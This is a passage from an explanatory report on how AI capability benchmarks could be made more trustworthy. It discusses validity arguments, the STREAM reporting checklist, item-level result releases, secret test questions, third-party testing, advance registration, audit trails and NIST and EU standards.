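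| Third-party testing | Favourable settings and unreported runs | Both |
| Advance registration | Choosing tests or variants after seeing the scores | Weaker incentives |
| Audit trail | Known faults that readers never hear about | Both |

### Stating what a score is supposed to show

Developers could apply Kane's method by publishing a written validity argument beside each capability claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) lists questions that such an argument should answer, using problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example. A developer who claims that a model can reason because it solves these problems should address whether the model's accuracy on them predicts how well it does on tests of common-sense reasoning, and whether the problems require every part of reasoning and nothing else. A developer without good answers could still make the narrower claim that its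 model solves olympiad problems.

The main drawbacks of writing out the argument are that it takes specialists' time and makes the announcement less exciting. A benchmark's makers could write much of the argument once, leaving each developer to defend only its own claims. There is little evidence yet on whether readers would draw better conclusions. A developer could also write a bad argument, but critics could challenge it more easily than an unstated one.

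Guidance for outside evaluators already recommends some of this. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. It also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators toward qualities a computer can easily score. That pressure could explain some of the agreement among developers, since automatically graded tests are easy to run whether or not they measure the right thing.

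### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

Readers also need to know how a test worked. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, is a checklist for reporting benchmarks that help show whether a model could assist someone with chemical or biological weapons. Its items include the number of questions, the grading, the safeguards active during testing and the scores of human experts.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

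No report came close to meeting all 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Missing details about a test can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question, and the models may have reached its practical ceiling, so the equal scores don't necessarily show a lack of progress. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

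Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison favours the model.)

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The companies had published the reports before STREAM existed, so the results show what it could add but not whether developers will follow it. Much of the missing information would be easy to provide because it already appears in the papers that introduced the tests. Some details could help attackers or competitors, and Reed and colleagues suggest showing those to an independent party that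 can publicly vouch for the methods.

### Releasing results for each question

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that whoever runs a benchmark publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. These records could help people find broken questions, which a checklist can't do. The paper demonstrates two uses for them with OpenEval, a public collection of such records.

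One is to find questions that don't separate strong models from weak ones. If $x_i$ is a model's score on item $i$, the item's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between that score and the total on all the other items:

$$r_i=\operatorname{corr}\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}x_j\Big)$$

One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well on the rest of the test usually got it right. Other questions had values near zero or below. A negative value may mean that the answer key is wrong or that the question measures something different from the rest, so a person still has to read the question.

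The other use is to check what a group of questions has in common. One part of bAbI, an older test, is supposed to measure simple deduction. In a typical item, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, the groups closely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Apparently, models differed in how well they could deduce and also in which animals they tended to name, a difference that a total score would have hidden.

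Item-level results also make comparisons between models more precise. Suppose two models score 74% and 72% on the same 1,000 questions. Judging from the totals alone, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the lead could easily be chance. But if only the first model solves $b$ of the $n$ questions and only the second solves $c$, the standard error is

$$SE=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

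With $b=40$ and $c=20$, the standard error is 0.8 points, and the two-point lead is unlikely to be chance. With $b=160$ and $c=140$, the models' total scores are the same as before, but the standard error is 1.7 points, and the lead may well be chance.

Publishing the data doesn't require running the models again, because the responses already exist, but someone still has to convert them to a common format, check them and store them. The more serious objection is that publishing questions makes contamination more likely. According to the paper, developers can filter known questions out of their training data, but this only works if they choose to do it. Its other suggestions are to hold some questions back, give access only to approved researchers, or delay publication.

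Another compromise would be to identify questions only by number. Outsiders could still calculate each question's discrimination and compare models precisely. But they couldn't have discovered the problem with bAbI this way, because that required seeing the answers.

### Secret questions and who keeps them

Secrecy protects a test only if the people who hold the questions are trustworthy, and FrontierMath's questions were never secret from OpenAI. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose treating AI tests more like school exams. The organisers would keep the questions secret until the models had answered them, then publish them and never use them for scoring again. Outsiders could then look for faults, and memorising old questions would bring no advantage.

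A shared benchmark is fairest when its writers finish the questions before any of the models comes out and all the models are tested at the same time. This requires a constant supply of good new questions. It also makes a spring model harder to compare with an autumn one, because they are tested on different questions.

Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench, in which volunteers write tests and other volunteers review them. Before testing, an author publishes a hash, a short code computed from the test files. Changing the files would change the code, so the author can't swap questions after seeing the results. Reviewers also recheck a random sample of the scores. If an author has falsified a share $f$ of them and reviewers check $m$, the chance of catching at least one is about

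$$1-(1-f)^m$$

If 5% are false, checking 20 catches one about 64% of the time, and checking 60 does so about 95% of the time.

A hash doesn't stop an author from secretly giving the questions to a developer. Wohnig and colleagues would discourage this by comparing results across authors and making cheats forfeit a deposit. They also want models to run in a sealed environment, but the prototype sends questions to servers that the developers provide. A developer could therefore record the questions while an older model answers them, and train its next model on them before the organisers retire the questions.

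PeerBench's rating system also encourages reviewers to copy each other. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see each other's ratings of the same test. A reviewer who reports a fault that earlier reviewers missed may therefore lose reputation. The same kind of copying can lead developers to settle on a poor benchmark. Wohnig and colleagues report no trial of how well the system catches faults or cheating.

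A government agency can hold the questions instead. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program starts with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and only a limited number of outside models. NIST cautions against assuming that results on so few tasks predict performance elsewhere. For now, the program doesn't replace the coding and reasoning tests in release reports.

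### Having someone else run the test

An outside tester can grade every model the same way and record every attempt, which stops developers from choosing favourable settings or repeating a test until the score improves. Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST or the industry consortium MLCommons as possible hosts, with modest fees from developers and public money to help academics take part.

Identical settings can still be unfair, because a prompt that works well for one model may make another look worse than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same scoring rules for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A tester could keep adjusting a prompt until a favoured model did well, so the network also asks evaluators to document each change and its effect.

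Outside testers still need access to the models, and developers can limit it. Reed and colleagues note that pre-release testing sometimes happens under severe time pressure. Even an evaluator with good access may not be free to publish what it learns, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its assessment. A tester that charged developers would also depend on them for income, as Arena does.

Public funding would reduce the dependence on customers, but a voluntary government program still relies on developers' cooperation. Governments also get tests from companies with their own interests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI made DualChem, a test of chemistry risks for government agencies, in partnership with NIST's AI center. Scale also sells training data to developers, a conflict of interest that government involvement doesn't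 remove.

### Committing to tests in advance

An outside tester can't prevent a developer from advertising only the tests on which its model did well. To prevent that, the developer would have to register the model version, the tests, the settings and the number of variants before testing, and publish every result afterward.

Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which scores higher on each of ten tests. A developer that names three tests in advance has a one-in-eight chance of leading on all three. If it chooses the three after seeing the results, it only needs to have led on at least three of the ten, which happens about 95% of the time.

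Registration takes little effort but is hard to enforce on a public benchmark. A developer could run all ten tests privately, then register only the three where it beat its competitors. To prevent this, someone else would have to hold the questions and log every run, so registration works best alongside private questions and third-party testing. Arena already controls access to its voters, so it could count every variant a developer tests and publish all the scores.

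Developers could also say in advance which results would change their conclusions. STREAM includes this as a criterion, and none of the three reports met it. OpenAI sets such thresholds internally, and Anthropic has published thresholds for individual tests, but neither company's report explained what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion about risk. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing provisional thresholds that a company can revise, because a rigid rule might force it to rely on a test later found to be flawed.

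### Attaching an audit to the score

Registration fixes the choice of tests before anyone knows the results. Audits help later, when people have found faults in a test that developers still report. For coding leaderboards, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the grading contained, and how they checked for leaked answers. If some tasks were sounder than others, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for the sounder ones.

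SWE-bench Pro shows why this would help. The AI agents in OpenAI's audit counted 531 of its 731 tasks as sound. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 472 of all the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 passed about 585. Because OpenAI didn't say which tasks were broken, Sol's score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 51% to 89%, and Fable 5's from 73% to 100%. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures which model did better on the sound tasks, but they could if they had a list of the broken tasks and each model's results by task.

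The list would also limit the effect of incentives. A company that criticises a benchmark it trails on would have to show whether the faults had affected its ranking, and one that keeps advertising a high score would have to show how much of that score came from sound tasks.

Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) as evidence that leakage checks matter. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding problems most and least similar to their training data. Common problems may also be easier, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

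The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks, about which outsiders know even less. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or giving any rival's score. Even with an audit trail for such a test, outsiders would have to trust the company unless someone independent could see the questions.

Manual audits are expensive. Auto Benchmark Audit could reduce the cost, but people would still need to check its findings. An audit trail also can't guarantee that developers will respond well to the problems it records. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing SWE-bench scores despite their own footnotes about memorisation.

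### What official standards ask for

Governments could encourage or require several of these safeguards. NIST has drafted a voluntary guide called AI 800-2, which it announced on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. It has three parts:

1. Define the purpose of the evaluation and choose benchmarks that suit it.
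2. Design the test procedure, run it, keep track of the results and look for bugs.
3. Analyse the uncertainty, share the details and qualify any claims.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. It also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports both ideas but says the draft pays too little attention to reliability.

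The researchers argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Over five attempts at each task, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only about 17%, because $0.7^5\approx0.17$. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but couldn't do that with the second. In tests of 14 models, the researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

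In comments on the guide, EPIC (2026), a digital-rights group, and 17 other organisations asked NIST to make civil rights an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending.

The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The international guidance of July 2026 still linked to the draft, and NIST listed no final version among its updates in early December. Even a final version would be voluntary.

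The EU has a more formal code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the international guidance, the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result isn't caused by a fault in the test, such as an unfair grading program. Reproducibility would be hard to show if a developer left out the test settings. But the chapter concerns severe risks, so it would not generally cover a coding score that a company publishes to attract customers.

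Requirements of this kind leave the choice of test open, whereas an official list of benchmarks could keep a poor test in use. If a regulator had required SWE-bench Pro while OpenAI was recommending it, developers would have had to keep reporting scores on it even after OpenAI found the broken tasks. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date for each test or requiring a fresh audit before renewing it. Setting standards only for methods avoids the problem but lets each developer choose a convenient test.

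Another NIST draft moves further away from fixed lists. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build evaluations for their own purposes. A hospital and a bank that used it would probably learn more about how well a model suits their work, but they would have to pay for their own tests and could no longer compare their results directly.
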